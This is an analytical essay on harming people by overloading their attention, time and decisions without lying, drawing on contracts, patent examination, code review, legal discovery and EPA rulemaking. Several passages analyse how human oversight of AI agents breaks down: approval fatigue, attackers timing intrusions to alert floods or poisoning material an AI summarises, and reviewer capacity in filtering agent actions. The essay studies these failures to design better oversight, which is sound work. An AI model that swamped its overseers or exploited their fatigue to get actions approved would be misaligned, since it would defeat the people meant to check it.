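# Overwhelming human attention, reaction time and decision-making without deception

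## What it means to overwhelm someone without deceiving them

Overload without deception is harm caused by exceeding a person's capacity to read, react or decide, without giving them a false belief. It can happen whenever someone has limited time to check things, as when a buyer has a contract to sign or an operator faces a screen full of alarms.

A contract can overwhelm a buyer without deceiving her. For example, a woman is buying a small manufacturing firm, and the seller's lawyers send her a 4,000-page file in which every page is accurate. A former employee warns her that one clause will make her liable for the seller's old debts, but he cannot remember where it is. Her bank's loan offer expires tomorrow, so she must sign by then. The file takes about 133 hours to read at two minutes a page, and she has perhaps twenty. She can sign without having found the clause or give up the purchase.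 She signs, and a year later she loses the firm because of the clause.

At no point did she believe anything false. She knew that the clause existed and that she had not found it.

### A two-part test

A case counts as overload if the person would have averted the harm given the same information and enough time, and if correcting a false belief would not have protected them. The buyer's case meets both conditions. With another month she would have read the file and found the clause, and she had no false beliefs to correct.

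Both questions should be read narrowly. "The same information" rules out concealment, because if the seller had left the clause out of the file, a year of reading would not have revealed it. "Enough time" means enough time for the person with the skills they already have. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes the economist Martin Shubik as saying that one can "easily swindle the unwary" with financial details and footnotes they do not understand. Some of Shubik's stockholders are overloaded, because they could work through the footnotes if they had a free month. Others lack the training to follow them in any amount of time.

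The second question is about errors, not gaps in knowledge. A friend who told the buyer "look at page 2,917" would have saved her by supplying a fact she lacked, without changing any belief she already held. If filling gaps counted as correcting errors, nearly every avoidable harm would be deception.

### Attention as the thing in short supply

Shubik made his remark as a discussant of a talk by Herbert Simon. Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) treats attention as a resource that information uses up. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) begin with neighbours who bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit. As rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce. In the same way, Simon argued, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", so people have to ration their attention.

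Simon also argued that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. He suggested that his friends include their reading time when they calculate what their newspaper costs. In the sale of the firm, the seller's lawyers can attach a thousand pages of existing records in a few minutes, but the buyer needs another 33 hours to read them.

His father had taught him a rule for such situations: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." A fast talker can make an argument that nobody can refute on the spot, and the listener finds the flaw the next day. The rule gives the listener that extra day. It does little for the buyer, whose loan offer will be gone by then, and delay generally protects people only when they lose little by waiting.

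Karl Deutsch, the other discussant, objected that attention is more than a spotlight. In Caulfield's summary of Deutsch's list, a person has to recognise what deserves attention, keep track of it, interpret it, choose a response, carry the response out and learn from the result. Overload can cause a failure at any of these steps. Extra pages mostly make it harder to recognise what deserves attention. With a very fast event, a person may recognise and understand what is happening but have no time to carry out a response.

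The seller could exhaust the buyer by five routes without writing a false word:

- more items, such as another 3,000 pages of accurate maintenance records
- harder items, such as a clause that takes effect only through definitions in four separate schedules
- a badly timed moment, such as the evening on which she is closing another deal
- less time, with the file arriving on the last day when it was ready three weeks earlier
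- more separate decisions, with the contract split into 600 consents that each need a yes or a no.

More or harder items raise the review load, which is the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. Bad timing and a short deadline cut review capacity, which is the time reviewers have to work at the depth the task requires. Splitting the contract can also lead to approval fatigue, where people who face many requests tend to start approving them without reading.

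### Deception, threats, persuasion and manipulation

If the buyer stays the same and the seller changes his method, the two questions give different answers.

| What the seller does | Would enough time have saved her? | Would correcting a false belief have saved her? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends 4,000 accurate pages before a real deadline | Yes | No | Overload without deception |
| Sends the same pages and invents the deadline | Yes | Yes | Deception that works through overload |
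| Leaves the debts out of the file and makes selected true statements that imply there are none | No | Yes | Deception |
| Threatens to ruin her brother unless she signs | No | No | Coercion |
| Gives her good reasons and a month to weigh them | No | No | Persuasion |

Thomas Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as "intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs". True statements can do this too, and philosophers use the word "palter" for a true statement that someone makes in order to imply a falsehood. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* is Bill Clinton's present-tense statement "There is no improper relationship", which he meant people to take as a denial that there had ever been one. Someone misled by a palter needs correct information, because more time to study the words would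 not help.

The invented deadline is harder to classify because the volume of paper harms the buyer, but the lie creates the shortage of time. It counts as deception because one sentence ("the bank will hold the offer until the 30th") would have protected the buyer. A deadline that the seller really does impose is not a lie, even if he could relax it. It may still be unfair, but the two questions do not settle whether it is.

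Threats work on people who fully understand their situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes Michael Kligman and Charles Culver's account, in which incentives are coercive when they are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. The strength of those incentives doesn't depend on how much time the person has to read.

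Even honest persuasion can harm people. In a case that the philosopher Moti Gorin constructed, James stands to inherit from Jacques, who believes that life without God would be meaningless. Hoping that Jacques will kill himself, James gives him rational arguments that God does not exist. Jacques follows the arguments, accepts them and kills himself. James offered only what he took to be good reasons, and Jacques had the time and the ability to weigh them. The absence of trickery is therefore not enough to identify overload, and we also have to ask whether the person had enough time.

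Some overload is manipulation, but not all of it. On Robert Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of the norms for them. Attention falls short when a person gives too much of it to something less relevant to the choice, so distraction can count as manipulation even without a false belief. This account leaves out the buyer, who may spend all twenty of her hours on the right schedules and still miss the clause. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which also leaves her out because she can see the whole pile on her desk.

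The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, lists "overloading" as a separate category in its *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023). Overloading means burying users under requests, information or options so that they give up and accept some use of their data. One type is continuous prompting, in which a platform repeats a request at every visit until the user tires of refusing and gives in. The request can be truthful every time. The Board also describes a pattern of distraction called "Look over there". In one example, a platform offers people who are deleting their account a copy of their data, which is useful, but then fails to return them to the deletion page.

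The Board defines deceptive design patterns in terms of unintended, unwilling or harmful decisions, and does not require a false belief. The broad label does little harm to enforcement, because the Board starts from the duty to process data fairly. It is less helpful to someone looking for a remedy, because a user worn down by truthful requests has no mistaken belief to correct.

### Does an overloaded person always end with a false belief?

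A critic can accept the examples and still deny that overload is distinct from deception. On this view, a buyer who signs a contract must believe that nothing in the file will ruin her. If that belief is false and the seller caused it by giving her too much to read, he has deceived her by a slower method.

Some philosophers go further and don't require a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's account of "negative deception", in which one person causes another to lose a true belief or prevents them from gaining one. An example is hiding a section of the newspaper so that someone won't learn of an earthquake. On this account, burying the clause also looks very much like deception.

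James Edwin Mahon replies that keeping a person in the dark leaves them ignorant, which differs from being mistaken. Someone who does not know the capital of Estonia is in a different state from someone who thinks it is Riga. The buyer is ignorant, not mistaken. She has no belief about page 2,917, and she has a true belief about the file as a whole, which is that it contains the clause. She took a risk by signing. She may have put the chance of ruin at one in ten and thought the firm worth it, and that estimate may have been sound even if she was ruined.

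This shows that the objection is wrong to say "always". It will not satisfy critics who think that acting as if something is safe is the same as believing it safe, or who prefer Chisholm and Feehan's wider definition. The disagreement with them is largely about words, and a practical difference remains. One sentence can correct a mistake, but the buyer needs 133 hours of reading to learn what he doesn't know, unless someone shortens the file or points to the page.

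In some cases the reply fails completely. Suppose a man supervises an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row. Before each action, the agent sends him an approval prompt asking him to allow or refuse it. He reads the first 300 prompts, and all the actions are harmless. By then he believes they always are, so he approves the next one without reading the prompt, and the action deletes a customer database. Telling him "One of today's prompts is dangerous" would have made him start reading again. The answer to the second question is therefore yes. He has a false belief, even though nobody told him anything untrue.

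Whether anyone deceived him depends on how the 300 harmless prompts came about. If an attacker arranged them to make him confident, the attacker created evidence for a false belief, which meets even Mahon's own, stricter definition of deceiving. If nobody arranged them, the man is mistaken, but the many philosophers who think deception must be intentional would say that nobody deceived him.

His colleague at the next desk correctly believes that nearly all the prompts are harmless and that she cannot read every one, and she approves the same database deletion. Their approval logs look identical, but warning both reviewers about the next batch can help tell the cases apart. If the warning alone is enough for a reviewer to catch the dangerous prompt, a false belief probably caused the earlier mistake. A reviewer who still misses it because there are too many prompts to read is overloaded. The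 check is imperfect, since a warning also makes people try harder.

### Deliberate attacks and by-products

Neither question depends on what the seller wanted. He may have padded the file to hide the clause, or his lawyer may attach everything out of caution. Caulfield quotes an example of Simon's in which nobody meant any harm. A foreign office's teletypes fell behind with incoming dispatches when a lot was happening in the world, so it replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently no one asked whether the people who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could handle the larger volume.

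In *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, Persson (2017) derives both kinds of overload, unintended and deliberate, from one economic model. Firms competing for consumers' attention can together supply so much information that consumers end up knowing less. A single firm that is legally required to disclose information may deliberately overload its customers to obscure facts that matter to their finances. These results are theoretical, not measurements of real firms, but they show that the same loss of knowledge can occur whether or not anyone intends it.

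The remedies differ because an attacker adapts. The foreign office could have had someone sort the dispatches before printing them, and the dispatches would not have changed in response. A seller who is hiding a clause will move it once he learns which schedules the buyer reads first. In Persson's model, rules on the format of disclosure can help against deliberate overload, but even a rule requiring an easy-to-understand format can fail if the firm makes the product itself more complicated. Regulators may then have to regulate the product's design. Another approach is to change what happens by default to an item that nobody reviews in time. If a buyer were not bound by a clause she had no fair chance to read, the seller would gain nothing by padding the file, though honest sellers would also have to allow more time.

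An attacker can exploit an overload that already exists. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a conceptual paper on the security of AI agents, Dykstra (2026) points out that intruders may act when defenders already have too many alerts, or exploit approval fatigue where agents generate many small changes. The excess of alerts may be unplanned, and the hostile act is choosing when to strike. Dykstra also describes attackers corrupting the material that an AI system summarises, so that the summary presents malicious activity as expected. That is deception, and a single intrusion could combine it with the timing. Defenders would then have to correct the false summary as well as cut the number of alerts, because people with too many alerts would be unable to read even a corrected summary.

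## The arithmetic of limited review

The buyer with the 4,000-page file had 133 hours of reading to do and 20 hours to do it in. Anyone who checks things for a living faces the same comparison. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes it as an inequality for patent offices, courts and journals, where AI can now produce submissions faster than people can check them:

V × L ≤ C

If V items arrive in a period and each needs an amount L of reviewer time at the required depth, the review load is V × L. Reviewers can check everything properly only while this load is no greater than their capacity C, the total reviewer time available in that period.

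Once the load is larger, coverage is the share of it that capacity can meet, or C/(VL). The buyer's coverage was 20/133, about 15%.

L has to be the time the task needs, even if the schedule allows less. If a manager halves the minutes allotted per file, the files still need as much reading as before. True coverage therefore stays the same, although the manager's figures now show half the load and higher coverage.

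### Skipping and skimming

A reviewer who is short of time can check some items properly and skip the rest, or she can skim them all. The buyer could read 600 of the 4,000 pages at two minutes each, or give every page 18 seconds. If the clause is equally likely to be on any page, and she would recognise it when she reached it, reading 600 pages gives her a 15% chance of finding it. Skimming is better only if she has more than a 15% chance of recognising the clause in 18 seconds. That is likely if the clause sits under a heading about the seller's debts, but unlikely if it takes effect only through definitions in four separate schedules.

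She can also improve on 15% by choosing carefully what to skip. This quick sorting is called triage, and software projects seem to practise it. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before the change joins the main version. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) compared pull requests from AI agents with those from people. In the typical project, almost nothing went in without review. Among the projects that did accept unreviewed changes, the unreviewed rate for agents' work was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For people's work, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. These projects seem to skip what they consider least risky, which is sensible unless someone puts a harmful change where reviewers expect a harmless one.

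He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software firm whose code output outgrew its capacity to review it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the firm was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled. The workload grew by even more than that, because the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

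Reviewers skipped some pull requests and skimmed others. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Her capacity for careful review seems to have stayed about the same, and the extra load went into approvals without comment.

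It is unclear how much harm this did. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%, and the share of changes that engineers later had to reverse did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reversals miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. The data also come from a single firm that is unusually keen on AI. Still, human review appears to be thinning elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Comments are a rough measure of care, since a reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add.

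Managers may not notice the shortfall, because they mostly count the errors that reviewers catch. In an invented example, a team checks 1,000 items containing 20 errors and catches 80% of them, finding 16 and missing 4. The next year it has to check 2,000 items containing 40 errors and, being stretched, catches only 40%. It records 16 errors again, but this time it has missed 24. Naito makes the general point that an institution gets feedback from the errors it detects, while undetected errors accumulate elsewhere.

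### Why queues explode near the limit

Reviewers skip or skim items when they have to finish on time. If every item must get a full review, items queue, and the wait can become very long even before the load reaches the reviewers' capacity.

Take one reviewer who can handle 10 items a day on average. Items arrive at random moments, and some take longer than others. The standard textbook model of such a queue, which also treats the review times as random, gives a simple result:

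mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

"Time in system" includes both the wait and the review. By Little's law, the average number of items in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time in system.

| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity in use | Mean time in system | Mean number of items in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
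| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 11 | 110% | no stable average | grows by about 1 a day |

A queue forms even when the reviewer can handle more items than arrive on average, because she cannot save her idle time for busier days. If she finishes early on a quiet Monday, the spare hours do not help her when 15 items arrive on Tuesday. She can clear Tuesday's excess only with spare capacity on later days. If she can review 10 items a day and 5 arrive each day, a backlog of 10 takes about two days to clear. At 9 arrivals a day it takes ten days, and at 9.9 it takes about 100, during which another busy spell will probably arrive.

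This is why a small extra load causes such long delays near the limit. Going from 5 arrivals a day to 5.5 adds about 11 minutes to the average item's time, counting only the hours in an eight-hour working day. Going from 9 to 9.9, also a 10% increase, adds nine days. If this reviewer is already handling 9 items a day, someone who wanted to paralyse her would need to send only one more genuine item a day. A small increase in capacity reverses the delay just as easily. If she has 9.9 arrivals a day and a part-time colleague raises capacity from 10 to 11, the average time falls from ten days to less than one.

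These waits depend on how much arrivals and review times vary. If items arrived at even intervals and each took the same time to review, 9.9 a day would cause no waiting. If they arrived at random but every review took the same time, the average wait at 9.9 a day would be about five days. Bursts of arrivals, such as complaints after a news story, make waits longer. The figures are also long-run averages, and a queue close to its limit can take years to reach them. If average arrivals exceed a reviewer's capacity, her backlog grows without end, however regular the arrivals and reviews are.

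A queue can be long even when each item needs little work. American patent applicants may wait several years for a final decision, even though an examiner spends an average of 19 hours on each application.

### When the load keeps growing

An overloaded office can bring its load back within capacity by hiring enough people. Naito's proof concerns how long the load stays within capacity if it grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount.

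Let the load start at W₀ and grow at a rate g, so that after t years it is W₀(1 + g)ᵗ. Let capacity start at C₀ and grow by a fixed fraction a of its starting level each year, so that it is C₀(1 + at). Call the starting ratio of capacity to load s, and suppose it is above 1, so the office begins with room to spare. The load catches up with capacity when

(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at)

The load always overtakes capacity, because the logarithm of the load rises by the same amount every year while the logarithm of capacity rises by less and less. The two curves cross only once, and the load stays ahead from then on. For instance, an office that begins with twice the capacity it needs and adds a tenth of its original staff every year runs out of spare capacity after about 3.9 years if its load grows by 30% a year.

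Extra capacity delays the crossing surprisingly little in this model. At 30% annual growth, doubling capacity postpones it by 2.6 years, because that is how long the load takes to double. A permanent 95% cut in load postpones it by 11.4 years. By then, an office that had cut 20,000 submissions to 1,000 would be back at 20,000. Both of Naito's figures assume that capacity stays flat after the change; if it keeps growing by a fixed amount, the delay is at least as long. Slowing the growth in load has a larger effect. With flat capacity, reducing that growth from 30% to 15% a year nearly doubles the time remaining, which is why Naito proposes caps and prices for submissions.

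Better AI does not necessarily help either. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the share that are harmful, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before, assuming it catches the same proportion of them.

The proof doesn't hold if capacity also grows by a percentage each year and that percentage is at least as high as the load's, because the load then never catches up. Much of the argument about AI review depends on this exception. Human reviewers are unlikely to multiply that fast, but automated ones might. In a short opinion piece, Martin Monperrus argues that people should stop checking what AI produces and let AI do the checking too, because review works only when the producer and the checker have similar bandwidth. Naito replies that where a person is accountable for the result, someone must also verify the AI checker, so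 the human limit returns. This reply is strongest in fields such as patent law and scientific peer review, where no mechanical test can establish that an answer is right. It is much weaker where a program can confirm the answer, and Naito leaves those fields outside the theory.

The mathematics is sound, but nobody has fitted the model to a real institution. Naito calls the basic inequality "an uncalibrated hypothesis", and the 30% is illustrative. Some evidence suggests that volume is rising. Preprint authors who took up language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background, and the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. But a one-off jump doesn't show that volume compounds every year, and Naito has no direct evidence that the time needed per item is growing. The argument also requires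 that anyone may submit. In a hospital where doctors check AI diagnoses of their own patients, the load follows the number of patients, so hiring may well keep up.

### What patent examiners do with less time

The inequality predicts that people given less time for the same task will do it less well. The United States Patent and Trademark Office has for decades given examiners in higher pay grades fewer hours per application, which in effect tests this prediction. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used promotions to study the effect of this reduction in hours.

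Each promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner has 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. In compound tools, one of the simplest, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promotion should not bring easier cases.

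Frakes and Wasserman gathered more than a million applications that the office had decided between 2002 and 2012, and matched them to staff records for about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, because the people who reach senior grades might have been lenient all along. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would not have separated the effect of temperament from the effect of having less time.

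Patent examiners' grant rates rose with every promotion. The rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at grade GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after controlling for years in the job. The office granted 68% of applications overall.

They also appear to have searched less. Examiners look for "prior art", earlier patents and publications that might show an invention is not new, and the finished patent lists what the examiner and the applicant each found. The examiner's share of that list averaged 55%, and it fell by 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or 2 points after allowing for experience. Rejections for obviousness also fell by about 5 points as a share of all rejections. These take the most time, because the examiner often has to piece together several older documents to show that the invention was obvious. An examiner can't skip an application, so she saves time by skimming,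 starting with the slowest part of the work.

No one can check the legal validity of hundreds of thousands of patents, so it is harder to establish whether the additional ones were bad. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventors who had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards and spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners, against an average success rate of 44%. If the pool of patents grows and its average quality falls, the added patents must be worse than average.

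Several other things change when someone is promoted, and the study tries to rule them out:

- *Experience.* If examiners simply became more lenient over the years, grant rates would climb steadily. Instead they jump at each promotion and eventually fall while the examiner stays in the same grade.
- *Pay.* Examiners also get raises within a grade, with no change in their hours, and grant rates do not keep rising with them.
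- *Supervision.* The last two promotions give examiners more authority to sign off their own work, but grant rates had already risen at earlier promotions that did not.

Some doubt remains about supervision, because managers may informally check trusted staff less closely at every stage. Foreign decisions are also only a rough guide to whether an American patent is valid. Still, an examiner who was short of time would have reason to cut back on obviousness rejections more than on other kinds, while one who had merely become lazier would have no particular reason to do so.

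Experienced examiners presumably work faster, so their L is smaller, and the office could reasonably give them fewer hours. But the results suggest that it cut their time by more than experience had saved. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7, the grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

### What happens to an item nobody reviews

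Examiners who are short of time seem to err mostly by granting bad applications, whereas random mistakes should also include refusals of good ones. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, reports that the extra grants seemed to contain more errors, but that applicants were no more likely to appeal against these examiners' rejections.

Patent law explains why examiners short of time tend to approve applications. An application counts as valid until the examiner shows otherwise, and approval needs almost no written justification. An examiner who can't set out grounds for rejection in the time available must therefore grant the patent.

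The default outcome is what happens to an item that nobody reviews in time. Overload lets harm through if unreviewed items go ahead, and blocks legitimate business if the system holds them. For example, a bank that holds every payment until someone has checked it will stop fraud on a busy day, but will also hold up people's wages.

The better default depends on how common harmful items are, how much damage each does and how much a delay harms everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harmful payment costs $10,000, holding a legitimate one costs $50, and a busy day leaves 100 payments unchecked. If one in 100 is harmful, letting them all through costs $10,000 on average, while holding them all costs $4,950. If only one in 500 is harmful, letting them through costs $2,000 and holding them costs $4,990. The two defaults break even when about one payment in 200 is harmful.

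A long hold can do damage. Frakes and Wasserman cite an estimate that another year of waiting for patents could cost the world economy close to $12 billion, because inventors delay new products and cannot be sure of their rights. They point out that the patent office has to trade delay against quality. On a fixed budget, spending more hours on each application means deciding fewer of them. The courts can strike down a bad patent later, but lawsuits are expensive. According to Jotwell, Frakes and Wasserman later estimated that giving examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million on patent prosecution and litigation.

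The default also affects who notices the overload. People complain when their items are held in a queue, but when items go ahead unreviewed, there is no queue and the office appears to be coping. The software firm kept work moving by routing much of it around human reviewers, and its official measure of success, the number of merged pull requests, reflected only the gain in speed.

An attacker can exploit either rule. If unreviewed items go ahead, he can flood the reviewer to get one harmful item past her. If they wait, he can hold up everyone else just by submitting enough genuine ones. A mixed rule, such as holding large payments and releasing small ones, limits both problems, but it gives him a reason to split one large payment into many small ones.

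### Why asking for more review can catch less

Having a person check every item to catch the harmful ones can let more of them through. In the following invented example, an AI agent takes 500 actions in a day, 10 of which are dangerous. Actions go ahead unless someone stops them.

An automatic filter picks out 50 actions that look risky, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, and sends them to a reviewer. She has 250 minutes, or five minutes for each action, and she catches 90% of the dangerous actions she sees. On average, she stops 7.2 of the 10.

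Her manager is unhappy about the two dangerous actions that the filter missed, so he has the agent send her all 500 actions. All 10 dangerous ones now reach her, but she has only 30 seconds for each action. Her catch rate drops to 30%, so she stops 3.

Sending her very little is no better, as a fuller version of the example shows.

| Actions sent to her | Dangerous actions among them | Her catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped |
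|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 95% | 4.75 |
| 50 | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| 150 | 9 | 70% | 6.3 |
| 500 | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The number of dangerous actions she stops rises at first, because the filter passes her dangerous actions that she has time to catch. It then falls, because each further batch contains few dangerous actions and takes time away from reviewing the rest. The 450 actions the manager added include only 2 dangerous ones.

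The manager's plan would work if she stayed careful enough. All 10 dangerous actions now reach her, so she would catch more of them than before if her catch rate were above 72%. Arithmetic can't tell us whether a real reviewer could manage that with ten times the work. Besides lacking time, a reviewer may become less careful with repetition. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) found the same rise and fall in a simulation of a reviewer checking an AI agent's actions, but assumed how quickly the reviewer tires rather than measuring it.

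The example also depends on the filter finding most of the dangerous actions while passing on few harmless ones. If it found only 3 of the 10, the reviewer would stop 2.7, fewer than when she skims all 500. The actions it misses go ahead unreviewed, so an attacker who learns what it misses can avoid the reviewer entirely. One precaution is to send her a few of the other 450 at random. Ten extra actions a day would take 50 minutes at her usual pace and would include one of the two missed dangerous actions about once every three weeks.

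## Large volumes of accurate material in courts, regulation, parliaments and markets

Most writers want to be read, so they edit their work first. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, gives the example of academics, who care about book sales, citations and teaching scores. A sender who doesn't want to be read has no such reason to be brief.

To overwhelm someone with accurate material, a sender must have a right or duty to submit it, so that the recipient can't turn it away. Each extra page must also take the sender little time or money to add. The recipient then has to either read the pages before acting or act without reading them. All of this was true of the sale of the manufacturing firm.

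The extra volume either hides things or causes delay, depending on the default outcome. Litigants and sellers can profit from hiding things, while an Italian senator tried to cause delay with so much material that producing it required software.

### Document production in lawsuits

Before trial in an American civil lawsuit, each side can ask the other for documents relevant to the case. The other side must hand over what the request covers, including anything that damages its own case. It usually knows its files far better than its opponent, and it can meet a request for one awkward memo by sending the whole archive that contains it.

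Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34(b)(2)(E) sets some limits on how a party to a lawsuit may hand over documents that the other side has requested. The party must produce them "as they are kept in the usual course of business" or sort and label them to match the categories in the request. Electronic files must also be reasonably usable.

The sender chooses between the two methods, and the first is usually cheaper. Wharton, Johnson and Betta (2009), in *Recent Decisions Limit “Usual Course” Production Under Rule 34*, describe it as a way for "savvy litigants" to reduce the cost of answering large requests. It can still help the recipient, who can use the company's own filing system to decide what to read. For example, a folder labelled "Boiler repairs, 2019" is easy to skip or to open first.

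That help disappears if the files arrive without their original order. In *Valeo Electrical Systems, Incorporated, Wipers Division v. Cleveland Die and Manufacturing Company*, Cleveland Die complained that it had to open thousands of files on 15 CDs one by one. It also accused Valeo of giving the files innocuous names to frustrate the review, and asked for the files to be matched to the 28 categories in its request. Innocuous names are not false, but the reader has to open every file.

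Judges disagree about who should sort the documents that one party hands over to another. In *Money Mailer, LLC v. Wade Brewer* (2020), Brewer complained that he had received thousands of pages with no indication of which request each one answered. The court's *Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Compel* restated the principle that a party may not dump a disorganised mass of documents on its opponent, and applied it to electronic files as well as paper.

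Other courts have been more lenient with senders. eDiscovery Law's *Rule 34(b)(2)(E)(i) “Documents” Does Not Include ESI* (2014) describes a dispute over about 20,000 pages. The court first leaned towards making the defendants match pages to requests, then decided that this part of the rule did not cover electronically stored information. eDiscovery Today's *No Further Organizing Needed for Production, Court Rules* (2024) reports a ruling in which Judge Dudek said the rule's drafters expected recipients to organise electronic files themselves, with search tools and at their own expense.

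There is a good argument for that view, since a recipient with searchable files can find every mention of a name in seconds and knows better than her opponent what she is looking for. Sorting by request can also be a large job with little benefit, according to a legal treatise quoted by eDiscovery Law. But a search finds only the words someone thinks to type. The buyer could have searched her 4,000 pages for "debts" and still missed a clause that took effect through definitions in four separate schedules.

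Searching also requires text that a computer can read. In *Venture Corp. v. Barrett* (2014), the plaintiffs sent a "grab-bag of PDF and native files", in the court's words as quoted by JD Supra. According to Past Paper Hero's *Venture Corp. Ltd. v. Barrett*, the court ordered them either to sort and label the files or to explain how they had originally kept them. They also had to supply searchable text and metadata (information about a file, such as its author and date). The order would reduce the time needed to review each document, though not the number of documents.

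The plaintiffs in *Venture* had to do roughly what the rule already required. If that is the worst that can happen, a party with something to hide loses little by sending disorganized documents first, since its opponent may run out of time or money before complaining. Sanctions make the attempt more expensive. In *Rothman v. Emory University* (1997), a federal appeals court upheld sanctions against a plaintiff who had answered document requests with large boxes of unsorted papers, many of them irrelevant, without matching them to the requests.

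### Comments on air pollution rules

Appeal courts in the United States often limit the length of a brief and specify its margins and font size. Federal agencies cannot limit the volume of material they receive in this way when they write regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment on it, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues the final rule.

Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases where a party gains control over an agency's decision through excessive information, whether or not it means to. Older theories attributed capture to regulators who wanted a job in industry or had grown too friendly with it. Information capture can happen even when officials oppose the outcome, because a party can wear them down without persuading them.

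The law on challenging agency rules in court encourages long comments. A company can generally sue over an objection only if it raised that objection during the comment period, in specific terms and with evidence, so its lawyers have good reason to raise every point they can think of. The agency has to answer the significant points, because a court may strike down the rule if it does not. To protect itself, the agency also adds technical detail to its explanation of the rule, which gives everyone else more to read.

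Groups with small budgets eventually drop out. This affects the agency too, because arguments between opponents help show which points are important. Without them, officials have to sort through a pile of material from one side by themselves. A federal appeals court called one record of more than ten thousand pages "a sump" into which the parties had thrown their papers.

The threat of a lawsuit seems to give this material much of its force. Another American law, the Data Quality Act, lets interested parties file any number of complaints, of any length, about information an agency has used. But the courts declined to review how agencies handle these complaints, and Wagner reports that the Act disappointed supporters who had hoped to use it against regulation. Public criticism of how industry used the Act may also have contributed to their disappointment.

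*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) looked for signs of this imbalance in 90 rules on toxic air pollution, nearly all those the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued for major sources. Each rule covered a different industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. Law students used the EPA's index of contacts for each rule to record who had contacted the agency, when and how. They also recorded whether the EPA had strengthened or weakened its proposal in response to comments.

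Industry communicated with the EPA far more than public interest groups did at every stage before the final rule. While the agency was still drafting, it averaged 170 recorded communications per rule with industry and fewer than one with public interest groups. In the formal comment period, industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule, or 81% of the total, and public interest groups sent 2.4. Industry commented on all 90 rules, and public interest groups on fewer than half.

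Commenters raised about 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA changed its proposal in response to about 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. The EPA rejected about a third of the suggestions for weakening its proposals and more than half of those for strengthening them.

After the rules became final, the EPA revised about 70% of them at least once. The revised rules averaged five revisions each, and most of those revisions had no new comment period. A small organisation that wanted to protect what it had won would have had to keep monitoring the rules for years.

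These figures show that participation was lopsided, but they are weaker evidence of overload. Wagner and colleagues counted contacts and comments but did not measure how many hours officials had or how carefully they read. The EPA also prompted about half of industry's communications during drafting by formally requesting information.

Technical mistakes in proposals could also explain the link between comments and changes. A proposal with many mistakes would attract many comments from industry and need many corrections, even if officials had unlimited time to read. Changes in industry's favour rose with the number of comments from public interest groups too, apparently because some rules attracted more comments from everyone. The EPA also had a legal reason to prefer cutting requirements to adding them, since a new requirement could force it to hold another round of comments.

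The coding has problems too. The EPA seldom named the commenters behind a change, so the study assumed that every weakening change came from industry and every strengthening change came from public interest groups. When different students coded the same material, their agreement was poor on some measures, with a lowest score of 0.36.

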